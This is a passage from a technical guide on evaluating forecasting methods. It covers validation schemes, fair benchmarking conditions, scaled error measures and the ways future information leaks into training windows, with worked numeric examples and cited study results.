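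A test on the most recent data has the smallest bias in this example, but it covers the fewest outcomes, so chance affects it more. Which effect matters more depends on the speed of the change. Schnaubelt varied the shrinkage of the coefficients from zero to 30%. Below about 6%, all the schemes except the last block did about equally well. Between 6% and 18%, the schemes that kept the dates in order and used several origins were the most accurate. Above 18%, the last 10% alone was the best guide.

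The length of the series matters too. With the shrinkage fixed at 10%, k-fold validation, especially in its blocked form, was the most accurate for series shorter than about 2,000 values, which includes most business series. Cerqueira and colleagues saw no such effect when they varied the length of simulated series from 100 to 3,000 values, but those series were all stationary.

Schnaubelt also tested the schemes on daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 1990 to 2015, using models that predicted whether each stock would beat that day's median return. Every scheme understated the later error rate. For a random forest, shuffled k-fold understated it by 0.89 percentage points and the rolling window by 0.19. Models for this task are typically right about 54% of the time, four points better than chance, so the k-fold understatement is more than a fifth of that margin.

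### Estimating an error and choosing a method

A scheme that estimates errors accurately does not always pick the best method. Suppose three methods later have errors of 10, 11 and 12. One scheme estimates them as 11, 10.5 and 12, which is off by only 0.5 on average but ranks the second method best. Another estimates 7, 8 and 9, which is off by 3 every time but ranks the right method best. A shop that sizes its safety stock by the expected forecast error needs the first scheme, while someone who only has to choose a method is better off with the second.

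Schnaubelt also distinguishes estimating a method's error, which mainly requires low bias, from choosing between methods, which mainly requires low variance. A bias that is the same for every method leaves the ranking unchanged, but the bias from shuffled folds is larger for methods that memorise.

Cerqueira and colleagues (2021) tested how well ten validation schemes select a forecasting model. They took 3,111 series of at least 500 values, most of them daily series from the M4 competition. For each series, they used each scheme to select one of 50 candidate models based on the first 70% of the data, then checked which model performed best on the last 30%.

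The schemes rarely picked the best model, with success rates of 7% to 10%, against 2% for a random pick. But the models they picked were nearly as good. For nine of the ten schemes, the RMSE of the chosen model was typically about 0.3% above that of the best available one. For the single holdout, the gap was 0.58%. Shuffled k-fold was the worst scheme at estimating errors in the earlier work, but its gap was only 0.04 percentage points larger than the best scheme's. The gap varied widely across series for every scheme, and each one sometimes picked a model much worse than the best.

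Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that, apart from the single holdout, the choice of scheme makes a negligible difference to model selection. Two features of the study limit this conclusion. The 50 models came from 11 algorithms with different settings, so the candidates probably included models similar to the best one, and choosing one of those instead adds little error. All 50 also forecast one step ahead from lags alone, the setting where shuffled folds are safest according to Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018). The results could differ for models with other inputs or a 30-day horizon.

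Choosing a model was harder on short series. On the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 values, most schemes lost between 1.3% and 1.5%, while the single holdout lost the most, 2.25%. The next worst, at 1.70%, was a rolling scheme that divides the early part into ten blocks, trains on one block and tests on the next. It found the best model only 4% of the time. Each block holds fewer than 70 values on these series, so the scheme ranked models by how well they learn from so few observations, although the final fit would use up to 700. The repeated holdout also uses a fixed-length window, but its window covers 60% of the early part, and it lost 1.40%. On short series, a rolling window needs to be long if the final model will train on all the data.

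### Splitting by series as well as by time

These studies fitted a separate model to each series, except in Schnaubelt's stock test. A global model is trained jointly on many series, so it can also be tested on series left out of training. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque, 2026) compared time-wise validation, which trains on the early part of every series and tests on what follows in the same series, with series-wise validation, which trains on the early part of some series and tests on the later part of others. In series-wise validation, the model uses the history of a test series to make the forecast but has not trained on that series.

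The researchers tested ten neural network architectures on 11 datasets with 5,776 series in total, including tourism, electricity and traffic data. They used each validation scheme to estimate the error of every architecture and choose one. They then measured the actual errors on the last two forecast horizons of each series. In the main experiment, they hid 30% of the series entirely until this final test, as if these were new products or customers. A second experiment included no new series.

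The table compares time-wise validation with the six series-wise schemes. Errors are multiples of the average error of a seasonal naive forecast, and lower is better in the first two rows.

| | Time-wise, 30% new | Series-wise, 30% new | Time-wise, none new | Series-wise, none new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss in the estimated error | 0.109 | 0.120–0.141 | 0.092 | 0.105–0.127* |
| Error of the chosen model | 0.883 | 0.857–0.877 | 0.849 | 0.859–0.871 |
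| Best architecture chosen | 27% | 15–36% | 33% | 27–46% |

*Leaves out one bootstrap scheme whose average miss was 14.3.

Time-wise validation estimated the error most accurately in both experiments. It also led to the best final forecasts when no new series appeared, but when new series did appear, all six series-wise schemes led to better forecasts on average. In both experiments, time-wise validation ranked third of the seven schemes in how often it found the best architecture.

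Much of the series-wise advantage comes from one dataset, Weather, which has only 21 series. There, the model chosen by time-wise validation had an error of 1.115, against 0.920 to 0.976 for the series-wise choices. Without Weather, the average error falls from 0.883 to 0.859 for time-wise validation and from 0.857 to 0.850 for the best series-wise scheme, so the gap shrinks from 0.026 to 0.009. The researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds, and in one repeat time-wise validation beat two of the series-wise schemes on average error. Series-wise validation plausibly predicts later error better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

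Cerqueira and colleagues also recommend series-wise validation to users who worry about understating the error. Time-wise validation understated it in 32% of cases when there were new series, while four of the series-wise schemes did so in about 26%. But the recommendation doesn't hold for the simplest series-wise scheme, a single random split of the series. That scheme found the best architecture most often when there were new series, but it understated the error in 37% of cases, more than any other.

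The choice between the two kinds of split therefore depends on what the model will forecast. A grid operator with a fixed set of substations can validate by time alone, but a retailer that adds products every month has reason to hold some series out of training as well. The retailer can do this at each origin of a rolling evaluation and report errors separately for familiar and new products, since the best method may differ between the two groups.

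## Giving every method the same data and the same conditions

A validation scheme can rank forecasting methods only if it tests them all on the same data under the same conditions. In the ten-value series, the naive and drift forecasts both have an MAE of 1.5 on origins 5 and 6 and 1.0 on origins 7 and 8. An analyst who scored naive on origins 7 and 8 but drift on origins 5 and 6 would find that naive's error was a third lower, only because origins 7 and 8 were easier for both methods.

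Brigato et al. (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, trained about 5,000 neural networks to compare eight models on 14 datasets. Slight changes to the set-up or the error measure were enough to undermine the common belief that newly published models advance the state of the art.

### Comparing errors in pairs

Scoring methods on the same targets also makes the comparison more precise. Let $A$ and $B$ be the losses of two methods, such as their absolute errors, on one forecast each. The variance of the difference is

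$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

If the two forecasts are for unrelated dates, the covariance is zero and the variances add. If they are for the same date, the covariance is usually positive, because an event such as a strike or a heatwave makes that date hard to forecast with either method.

Suppose each absolute error is the sum of the date's difficulty, with variance 4, and an unrelated part specific to the method, with variance 1. Each error then has variance 5, and two methods' errors on the same date have covariance 4, so their difference has variance $5 + 5 - 8 = 2$. If the methods were tested on unrelated dates, the covariance would be zero and the variance would be 10. With 50 independent forecasts per method, the standard error of the average difference is 0.20 with pairing and 0.45 without. A true gap of 0.5 would be fairly clear with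 pairing and easy to miss without it. The unpaired comparison would need 250 forecasts per method to be as precise.

A date's difficulty cancels completely only if it adds the same amount to both methods' errors. If a storm doubles both errors, it also doubles the gap between them, and a few such dates can dominate the average difference. Pairing can increase the variance of that difference if one method tends to do well when the other does badly, as may happen when one forecasts a continuing trend and the other a return to the average. Pairing is still right, because an unpaired comparison can favour the method that was tested on easier dates. Tests of whether a difference in accuracy is larger than chance would explain start from these paired differences.

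The same logic applies to benchmarks made up of many datasets. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) compare forecasting models on 100 tasks, each with its own dataset, horizon and origins. To see how much a result depends on the choice of tasks, they draw 100 tasks at random with replacement, compare two models on that same draw, and repeat this 1,000 times. Separate intervals for each model's average would ignore that the same tasks are hard for both models. The paired intervals showed a clear lead for the top model, Chronos-2, but no clear difference between the next two, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5.

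### What has to match

| Condition | Fair arrangement |
|---|---|
| Series | Every method forecasts the same list of series |
| Origins | The same dates, starting once the method that needs the most history can start |
| Horizons | The same steps ahead, with separate scores for each |
| Predictors | The same information on offer at each origin |
| Refitting | The same schedule, or the one each method would have in use |
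| Tuning | The same search budget, spent on training data only |
| Failures | One fallback forecast, chosen in advance |

The choice of series can reverse a ranking even when everything else matches. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, compared TimesFM-2.5, a pretrained forecasting model that was given only the numbers, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general language model that was also given text about each series. Gemini did far better on an older benchmark with specially written text, but TimesFM-2.5 did slightly better on their new benchmark of real series and real news. Testing on more datasets reduces this risk. Roque et al. (2025), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, found that going from three datasets to six made researchers about 40% less likely to name the wrong method as best.

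The available predictors can matter as much as the method. Liu and colleagues kept the series, the language model and the prompt fixed and replaced only the text descriptions of events with better ones, and the average error fell by 7.3%. Anyone comparing two models who had given the better text to only one of them would have credited that model with the gain.

A fair comparison offers every method the same information and lets each use what it can. Some methods cannot use extra predictors, but it would be wrong to withhold them from methods that can. Running the same method with and without the predictors shows how much of its lead comes from them. Shchur and colleagues did this on 42 tasks with predictors such as prices or weather. The error of Chronos-2 was 47.0% lower than that of a seasonal naive forecast with the predictors, and 40.9% lower without them.

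Hewamalage and colleagues note that forecasters usually refit exponential smoothing and ARIMA models at every origin, but retrain most machine-learning models only occasionally and give them new inputs in between. A comparison that follows these habits varies the refitting schedule along with the model, so it does not show which model would be better if both were refitted equally often.

Tuning effort is harder to equalise. The clearest figures come from AutoML, software that selects and tunes machine-learning models automatically. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) audits a comparison in which one tool, ORCETRA, won on 57% of 513 datasets under a nominal limit of 60 seconds. On the datasets where it used no more time than one of its two rivals, it won between 43% and 49%, still the highest share of the three. The paper presents these figures as a diagnosis, not a corrected result, because running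 time depends partly on the dataset's difficulty. The audit also found that merging the original results with those of a later rerun raised ORCETRA's share to 61%, because the competitors' results had changed between the runs.

A common approach is to give every method the same number of tuning trials. This favours methods with few settings, since twenty trials explore two settings far better than they explore ten. Equal computing time favours methods that are fast to fit. Since every budget favours some methods, a comparison should at least state which budget it used.

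Many papers on neural forecasters copy the scores of competing methods from earlier papers. *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) does so only where the earlier paper used the same input length and horizons. That is a sensible minimum, but it does not ensure that the competing methods were tuned as much as the new one or that all the scores come from the same test points.

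### Forecasts that go missing

A method should not get a better score because it crashes or times out on some targets. Suppose two methods both have an error of 1 at each of eight ordinary origins. At two origins during a crisis, method B has an error of 4 and method A crashes. Averaging the errors of only the forecasts each method produced gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 1.6. Replacing A's two missing forecasts with naive forecasts, which have an error of 5 at those origins, raises A's score to 1.8.

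Dropping the two origins for both methods would make the comparison paired again, but it would hide how B does in a crisis and ignore A's unreliability. Using a fallback forecast is better because it resembles what a user would do when the software fails. Shchur and colleagues use the seasonal naive score for any task where a method fails, as an ensemble of classical statistical models did on four of the 100 tasks. *Tafsut* (2026), which introduces another forecasting model, fills in missing scores the same way in its comparison on these tasks.

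Forecasts can go missing from an evaluation without an error message. Code for neural networks processes test cases in batches of, say, 32, and the last batch is usually incomplete. *XCTFormer* (2026) explains that many older programs discarded this batch because averaging the batch scores would otherwise give it as much weight as a full one. This removes real forecasts from the evaluation, and the number removed depends on the batch size.

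Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *TFB*, measured the effect on ETTh2, a widely used set of hourly data from an electricity transformer. The test period has 2,880 hours and the forecasts run 336 hours ahead, which gives 2,545 origins. The table shows the error of three neural models and the number of origins lost at each batch size. The number lost is calculated from the figures above.

| Batch size | Origins dropped | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
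|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.487 | 0.412 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.414 | 0.483 | 0.408 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.400 | 0.473 | 0.402 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.375 | 0.454 | 0.392 |
| 256 | 241 | 0.356 | 0.436 | 0.383 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.348 | 0.425 | 0.374 |

FEDformer is the best model on the full test set, but PatchTST overtakes it once the batch size reaches 64. The dropped origins are the latest ones, and the scores imply that they were by far the hardest to forecast. On the last 497 origins, PatchTST's average error was about 0.72 and FEDformer's about 0.57, compared with 0.35 and 0.37 on the rest. The distortion is worse if the methods use different batch sizes. PatchTST with batches of 512 looks 15% better than FEDformer with batches of 32, although it is 2% worse on the full test set.

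Keeping the last batch and weighting each batch by its size fixes this, and *XCTFormer* describes doing so as the more common practice in recent work. In a rolling evaluation, counting the scored forecasts for each method and horizon shows whether any are missing. If the origin moves one step at a time, the count should be $T - W - h + 1$ for every method.

### Training on the loss that counts

Hewamalage and colleagues criticise papers that compare methods by MAE after training only their own method on absolute errors and all the others on squared errors. The median of the possible outcomes minimises the expected absolute error, while the mean minimises the expected squared error. A method trained on squared errors is therefore trained to forecast the mean, and evaluation by MAE penalises it whenever the mean and the median differ.

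Suppose a slow-selling product sells 0 units a day with probability 3/5, 1 unit with probability 1/5 and 4 units with probability 1/5. Its median daily sales are 0 units and the mean is 1.

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (trained on absolute error) | 1.00 | 1.84 |
| 1 (trained on squared error) | 1.20 | 1.55 |

Two copies of the same model, given the same data, would produce these two forecasts. The first looks 17% better by MAE and the second looks 16% better by RMSE, but neither contains more information about the product.

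*CMamba* (2024) introduces a neural forecaster trained on absolute error. The paper also reports results for the competing models trained on both squared and absolute error, and absolute error was better in 37 of 40 cases. If only the new model had used absolute error, part of its lead would have come from the loss. The new model still had the best average performance when all the models used the same loss.

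Some evidence suggests that the mismatch is often harmless. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Koutsandreas and others, which found that training on one error measure and scoring by another made an insignificant difference to accuracy. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. If the outcomes are distributed symmetrically, the mean and the median are the same, so the choice of loss matters mainly because some losses are more sensitive to outliers. The mismatch matters most for skewed series, such as sales of slow-moving products.

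Where the software allows it, the analyst should train every method to minimize the error measure used to compare them. Many classical programs fit only by squared error or something close to it. If the comparison includes one of these, reporting both MAE and RMSE shows whether the ranking depends on the error measure.

### Two benchmarks every comparison needs

The naive forecast is too easy to beat on a seasonal series. Suppose a café sells exactly 100 coffees on each weekday and 160 on each weekend day. The one-step naive forecast is wrong by 60 twice a week, on Saturday and Monday, so its MAE is 17.1. A method with an MAE of 10 has a skill score of 0.42 against the naive forecast, although copying the sales from seven days earlier would give no error.

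The seasonal naive forecast does this copying. With a season of $m$ steps, it is

$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = y_{t+h-mk}, \qquad k = \lceil h/m \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up, so $k$ is the smallest number of seasons that reaches back to data known at the origin. Hewamalage and colleagues regularly see papers at leading machine-learning conferences that test long-range forecasts of seasonal series only against non-seasonal benchmarks.

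The seasonal version cannot replace the plain one. On a random walk with $m = 7$, its one-step error is the sum of seven shocks instead of one, so its mean squared error is seven times as high. A comparison should include both, and a new method should have to beat the better of the two at each horizon.

The comparison should also include simple fitted models. Qiu and colleagues tested two old linear methods that the papers introducing recent neural models had left out. Vector autoregression, which forecasts several series from one another's past values, had an error of 0.462 on stock-market data, against 0.522 for the best of the four neural models. Linear regression narrowly won on wind-power data, but on flu data its error was 4.856, almost six times that of the best model. Leaving out methods because they are old can mean missing the best one, but a method that does well on one dataset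 may do badly on another.

### Scaled errors

The MAE of one product's sales cannot be averaged sensibly with that of another product that sells a thousand times as much. The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, divides each error by a typical error of a naive forecast on the training data of the same series:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{a}, \qquad a = \frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|y_t - y_{t-m}|$$

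Here $n$ is the number of training observations, and $m$ is the season length, or 1 for a series without seasons.

In the ten-value series, the first training window is 10, 12, 11, 13, so $a = (2 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.67$. Dividing the one-step MAEs by this gives a MASE of 0.63 for drift, 0.80 for naive and 1.03 for the window mean. The naive forecast's MASE is below 1 because its average error was smaller in the test period than in the training window. A method with a MASE of 0.9 would therefore have been less accurate than the naive forecast. A MASE below 1 proves that a method beats the naive forecast only if the naive forecast's own MASE is 1 or more, though many readers take any value below 1 as proof.

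The forecast horizon also affects MASE. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that the denominator comes from one-step forecasts, so scaled errors at long horizons can be many times larger than 1. On a random walk with normally distributed shocks, the naive forecast has a MASE of about 4 at 16 steps ahead. MASE values for different horizons are therefore comparable only if the denominator uses the same horizon as the forecasts.

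In a rolling evaluation, the analyst can compute $a$ once from the first window or again at each origin. Either choice is fair if all methods use the same value. If each method's denominator came from its own training window, methods with windows of different lengths would have their errors divided by different numbers. Shchur and colleagues point out a similar mismatch caused by software: a new version of pandas, a Python library for handling data, may infer a different season length for the same series, which changes the MASE even if the forecasts stay the same.

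### Averaging over many series

After putting the errors on a common scale, the analyst has to combine the results for many series. Suppose two methods forecast sales of three products whose naive errors, $a$, are 100, 10 and 1. Method A has a MASE of 0.3 on the first product and 1.1 on the other two. Method B has a MASE of 0.8 on all three.

| Summary | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
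| Average MAE | 14.0 | 29.6 | A |
| Average MASE | 0.83 | 0.80 | B |
| Geometric mean of MASE | 0.71 | 0.80 | A |
| Products with the lower error | 1 | 2 | B |

The first product almost entirely determines the average MAE, which is appropriate if a unit of error matters equally for every product. The average MASE gives each product equal weight, and the count of wins ignores how much the methods' errors differ.

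The geometric mean of $n$ values is the $n$th root of their product, so halving the error on one series offsets doubling it on another. This makes it well suited to ratios. If method A's error is half of B's on one series and double on the next, the arithmetic mean of the ratios is 1.25 whichever method is the denominator, so each appears 25% worse than the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. However, a method with zero error on one series gets a perfect overall score. Shchur and colleagues prevent this by limiting each ratio to between 0.01 and 100.

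They report both a skill score based on geometric means and a win rate, the probability that a model beats another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task. For point forecasts, the two measures order some of the mid-ranked models differently. The ensemble of classical models has a higher win rate than TFT, a neural network trained separately for each task (47.7% against 45.7%), but a lower skill score (16.4% against 20.5%). The ranking also depends on the measure in *It's TIME* (2026), a benchmark with 50 datasets. Of two pretrained models, TimesFM 1.0 has the lower geometric mean error (0.788 against 0.805), but VisionTS++ has the better average rank.

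Chronos-2 ranks first on both kinds of summary in both benchmarks. Several of its developers also built fev-bench, so its lead on the other benchmark is reassuring. A small lead is more likely than a large one to disappear when the weighting changes. The best protection against this is to choose the summary before seeing the results, based on how errors affect the user.

### One window length or each method's own

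It is not settled whether all methods should use the same amount of past data. In the ten-value example, the winner depended on the shared window of four observations. With a window of three and the same six origins, the MAEs would be 1.33 for naive, 1.33 for the window mean and 1.67 for drift, so drift would go from first place to last. Drift does better with four values because its slope then covers exactly one three-step cycle.

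In neural network research, the argument is mostly about input length, the number of past values a model receives for each forecast. This is separate from the training window, so a network can train on three years of hourly data but receive only the latest 96 hours for each forecast. Many studies give every model 96 values, a convention from an early paper on long-range forecasting.

*PHAT* (2026) explains that giving every model the same input length prevents one from winning because it saw more history, while separate lengths let each model work as intended. The paper uses separate lengths in its main results and adds a comparison at a common length. It concludes that its own model is still the best, but TimeMixer has lower error on the flu data by both measures.

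*Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (2025) argues for separate input lengths with the example of a sine wave that repeats every 100 steps. A linear model that receives 100 values can copy the value from one cycle earlier and make no error, but with only three values, a nonlinear model might beat it. This reasoning works for an irregular pattern that repeats every 100 steps, which is closer to real traffic or electricity use. It doesn't work for a noise-free sine wave, because two successive values are enough for an exact linear forecast of the next.

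Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025), in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, gave each model 20 tuning trials per dataset and horizon on seven standard datasets, with input lengths from 96 to 720 among the settings. For models that forecast each variable from its own past, tuning selected 96 in only 11% of cases. For models that combine several variables, it selected 96 or 192 in 55%. Giving every model an input length of 96 therefore puts the first group at a disadvantage. On weather data, Crossformer beat TimeMixer at 96 but lost to it at 336.

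Letting each method use its own input length is fair only if the length is tuned with the same effort for every method. Abdelmalak and colleagues describe a study that tried lengths of 480, 1,920 and 3,600 for its own method but kept every competing method at 96. *Multi-Order Wavelet Derivative Transform for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025) argues that using a single length "conflates equality with fairness", but it tunes the length only for its own model and leaves the others at their published settings, which may have been chosen for different data or horizons.

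Methods with different input lengths also tend to be tested on different targets, because a method that needs 720 past values cannot forecast as early in the series as one that needs 96. *Generative Pre-Trained Diffusion Paradigm for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2024) reports that earlier papers had test sets of different sizes on the same data because they used different input lengths. Starting every method at the first origin that the longest input length allows avoids this.

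A forecaster who has all the history and wants the most accurate method should let each method use its own length of history, because that is how the methods will run. The same goes for training windows. The forecaster should choose each method's lengths from the same list by the same rule, and choose again at each origin. A common length makes more sense if history is limited in practice. A retailer choosing a method for products with 60 days of sales should give every method 60 days, even if one would do better with three years.

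## Keeping future information out of each training window

A rolling evaluation can keep every date in order and still let future information into a forecast. Because test outcomes later become training data, the program that fits the methods has access to all of them. Hewamalage and colleagues add that separating the training code from the testing code is often impractical, so users must trust that the software handles the dates correctly.

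*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counts a forecast as admissible only if it depends solely on information available before the decision. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, likewise defines leakage by the time and purpose of the prediction. The same number can therefore be valid training data at one origin and leakage at another. For example, Tuesday's sales can be used to train a model for a forecast made on Wednesday, but not for one made on Monday.

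### Scaling and smoothing

Neural networks usually train better on inputs of similar size, so analysts often rescale a series to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting its minimum and dividing by its range. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) uses this rescaling as its example of leakage, because a minimum and maximum computed from the whole dataset depend on the test data.

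In the ten-value series 10, 12, 11, 13, 14, 13, 15, 16, 15, 17, the window at origin 4 ends at 13. Min-max scaling over the whole series turns this 13 into 0.43, which reveals that the series will later rise well above it. Scaling over only the four values in the window turns it into 1. The next value, 14, then becomes 1.33, outside the window's range of 0 to 1. A model that handles such values badly will also do so in real use, so the evaluation should include them.

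This leak helps some methods more than others. The minimum and maximum used for scaling affect the forecasts of neural networks and penalised regressions, but not those of the naive method, the window mean or an ordinary linear regression. The leak can therefore change the ranking.

The danger is greater for a global model if the analyst divides each series by its average over the whole history, including the test period. Suppose two products both sell 100 units a day up to the origin. Over an equally long test period, one sells 200 a day and the other 50, so their whole-history averages are 150 and 75. After scaling, the first product is at 0.67 at the origin and the second is at 1.33. A model that forecasts a return to 1 for every series will get both directions right.

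Leakage during preprocessing is easy to miss because this step doesn't involve fitting a forecast. *bioLeak* (2026), a paper on software for detecting leakage, cites a 2022 result by Moscovich and Rosset that preprocessing can bias cross-validation even when it ignores the outcomes. According to *Comment on "mbtransfer"* (2025), a published study that forecast the composition of microbial communities normalised all its samples together, including those it later used as forecasting tests.

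Smoothing can leak much more. A centred three-day average for day $t$ is $(y_{t-1} + y_t + y_{t+1})/3$, so it includes the next day's value. At origin 4 of the ten-value series, it is $(11 + 13 + 14)/3 = 12.67$. Multiplying by 3 and subtracting the two known values gives 14, the value to be forecast. A linear regression given the centred average and the last two observations will fit this formula and make no errors. An average of the latest three values, $y_{t-2}$ to $y_t$, avoids the problem.

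### Decomposition

Decomposition splits a series into components that add up to it, such as a slow trend and faster fluctuations. Variational mode decomposition (VMD), a popular technique, finds components that each vary around one frequency. It estimates them together from the whole input, so every value of a component depends on both earlier and later values of the series.

*A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites 15 papers that decomposed all their data before splitting the components into training and test sets. It also cites Wang and Wu, who found that adding one new point to a series significantly changes the components for earlier dates.

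Splitting the data before decomposing it doesn't fully prevent leakage. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *VMDNet*, point out that studies that split first still decompose a whole stretch at once. If an analyst decomposes a year-long test period this way, the components for January depend on data from December. Their method decomposes each input window separately, using only the values up to the origin. This took about 1.7 milliseconds per window, so computing time is little reason to decompose the whole period at once. Decomposition still helped without the leak, as removing the decomposition step raised the mean squared error by 7.8% on Polish electricity demand up to 336 hours ahead.

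Keeping future values out of the window makes decomposition harder. *Analysis of Empirical Mode Decomposition-based Load and Renewable Time Series Forecasting* (2020) compared the components that a related technique produces with and without knowledge of later values. The components differed near the end of the series, and the differences spread further back as the number of components grew. This affects the most recent values, which are usually the most important for forecasting. The training examples should have the same distortion near the end, because a model trained on clean components from the middle of a series would have to forecast from worse ones.

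*Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) decomposes the full history up to the origin and gives the model only the last few points of each component. It also describes an alternative: first extending the series with a simple model's forecasts, so that the latest real values are no longer at the end of the series.

### Input windows built before the split

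In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, Albelali and Ahmed (2025) tested the effect of building the table of lagged inputs and targets before splitting the data. They compared this leaky procedure with a clean one, in which they split the series first and built the rows within each part. They used 1,462 daily temperatures from 2013 to 2017 and an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of it.

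The experiment used three designs, all in date order: a 2-way split (80% training, 20% test), a 3-way split (70% training, 10% validation, 20% test) and 10-fold validation without shuffling. Each configuration was run ten times. The table shows the percentage by which average RMSE was lower in the leaky version than in the clean one.

| Days of input | Days ahead | 2-way | 3-way | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
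| 10 | 1 | 0.16% | 1.93% | 3.68% |
| 7 | 1 | 2.27% | 2.75% | 7.17% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.15% | 4.60% | 4.81% |
| 10 | 2 | −2.46% | 1.64% | 19.29% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.56% | 4.97% | 20.51% |

The leaky version had a lower error in every 10-fold comparison, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Two days ahead, the RMSE was 2.09 for the clean version and 1.68 for the leaky one, a gap of 0.40, but the clean result had a standard deviation of 0.47 across runs. The leaky error was also lower two days ahead than one day ahead (1.68 against 1.86), although the longer forecast should be harder. The gap three days ahead is clearer (2.89 against 2.30). Both versions of 10-fold validation train on later data, so the table shows only the additional effect of building the rows first.

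The small gaps for the 2-way split make sense. When the data are split by date, the inputs of a test row near the boundary include some training days, but a real forecaster would have had those values too. For one-step forecasts, no training target falls in the test period, so no future information leaks into training.

Albelali and Ahmed recommend always splitting first and building the rows within each part. A rolling evaluation cannot follow this literally when the test part at each origin is a single day, because that day contains no history from which to build a row. The workable rule is to assign each row to training or test by the date of its target, and to train only on rows whose target date is no later than the origin. The analyst can then build the table once for the whole series.

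### Publication dates and revised figures

A predictor can have the correct date and still be unavailable at the forecast origin. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a one-day-ahead model that uses summary statistics for the full current day. The model can't be run until midnight, so people who work from nine to five would receive the forecast on the day it was meant to predict. Ending each "day" at 5 p.m. would fix this, though it may cause other problems.

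Official statistics are published after the period they describe. If the March inflation figure comes out in mid-April, a table that lists it under March lets a model use it two weeks early. To prevent this, the dataset should record both the period each value describes and the day it became available, and training data should be selected by the second date. Some future values are legitimate inputs because they are known in advance, such as public holidays and prices the shop has already set. Tomorrow's temperature isn't known yet, so a demand model should use the weather forecast that existed at the origin.

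Future information that enters through data revisions is harder to spot. Statistical agencies often publish a first estimate of a figure such as economic growth, then correct it over the following months or years as more data arrive. A file downloaded today usually contains the corrected numbers, which no forecaster had at the time. Under Xu and colleagues' criterion, a forecast is inadmissible if it uses a correction published after its origin.

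Suppose a predictor's final value has variance 1, and the outcome equals that value plus noise with variance 0.5. The first estimate equals the final value plus an independent error with variance 0.25. A model fitted and evaluated on final values has a mean squared error of 0.50. In live use the forecaster has only the first estimate, and the same model's error is 0.75. Refitting the model on first estimates shrinks its coefficient from 1 to 0.8 and reduces the error to 0.70. A rival method that ignores this predictor and has an error of 0.60 would therefore rank below the model in the evaluation, even though it is more accurate in live use.

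When data are revised after publication, the analyst should fit the model and make the forecast using the figures as they stood at each origin. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps an archive of past versions of many US economic series. Where no archive exists, the analyst can leave out the affected predictor or lag it by long enough for the main revisions to be complete. The outcomes may also be revised, so the analyst should decide in advance whether to score forecasts against the first estimate or a later one, and use that version for every method.

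### Targets that have not happened yet

At origin $t$, a direct model for $h$ steps ahead can learn from a pair that starts at time $s$ only if its outcome is already known. Li writes the condition as

$$s + h \leq t$$

With $h = 7$ and an origin on a Sunday, the latest usable training pair starts on the previous Sunday. A program that takes every pair starting before the origin also includes six pairs whose outcomes fall on the six days after it. On a random walk, a method that copied the last of these outcomes would miss the seventh day by one shock, while the naive forecast would miss it by the sum of seven shocks. The method's mean squared error would be one seventh of the naive forecast's, which is impossible without a leak.

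Researchers in online forecasting, where a model updates its parameters as observations arrive, made a similar mistake for several years. *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage* (Lau, Shao and Yeung, 2025) illustrates it with four-step forecasts. In the usual set-up, the model at time 10 forecast times 8 to 11, although the first three values were already available. At time 11 it trained on the outcomes for 8 to 11. At time 12 the researchers scored its forecast for 9 to 12, so three of the four scored values had already been used for training. With a 48-step horizon, 47 of the 48 scored values would have been.

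In their corrected version, the model at time 10 forecasts times 11 to 14, and the complete target becomes usable only at time 14. This wait removes much of the benefit of updating. They tested this on ETTh2, the hourly transformer data. Forecasting 48 hours ahead, DLinear, a simple linear model, had a mean squared error of 6.25 with delayed updates and 3.39 with no updates. One hour ahead, where the wait is only one step, updating reduced the error from 0.47 to 0.39. PatchTST, a larger neural network, still gained from delayed updates at 48 hours, with an error of 5.72 against 6.57 without updates.

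Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Act Now*, also found that once the leak was removed, online methods could do worse than models that never update. *Incremental Multistep Forecasting of Battery Degradation Using Pseudo Targets* (2025) reports that FSNet, a well-known online method, did worse than expected when it was updated only after its targets became available.

Recent comparisons are stricter. *The Forecast After the Forecast* (2026) removed future outcomes from several competing methods before testing them, and *Unmix Drift* (2026) allows updates to use only information available at the current time. A method can learn from the part of the target that has already arrived, without waiting for the rest. At time 11 in the example, Lau and colleagues' own method uses the one known value and fills in the other three with the model's latest forecasts.

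### Series that reveal each other's future

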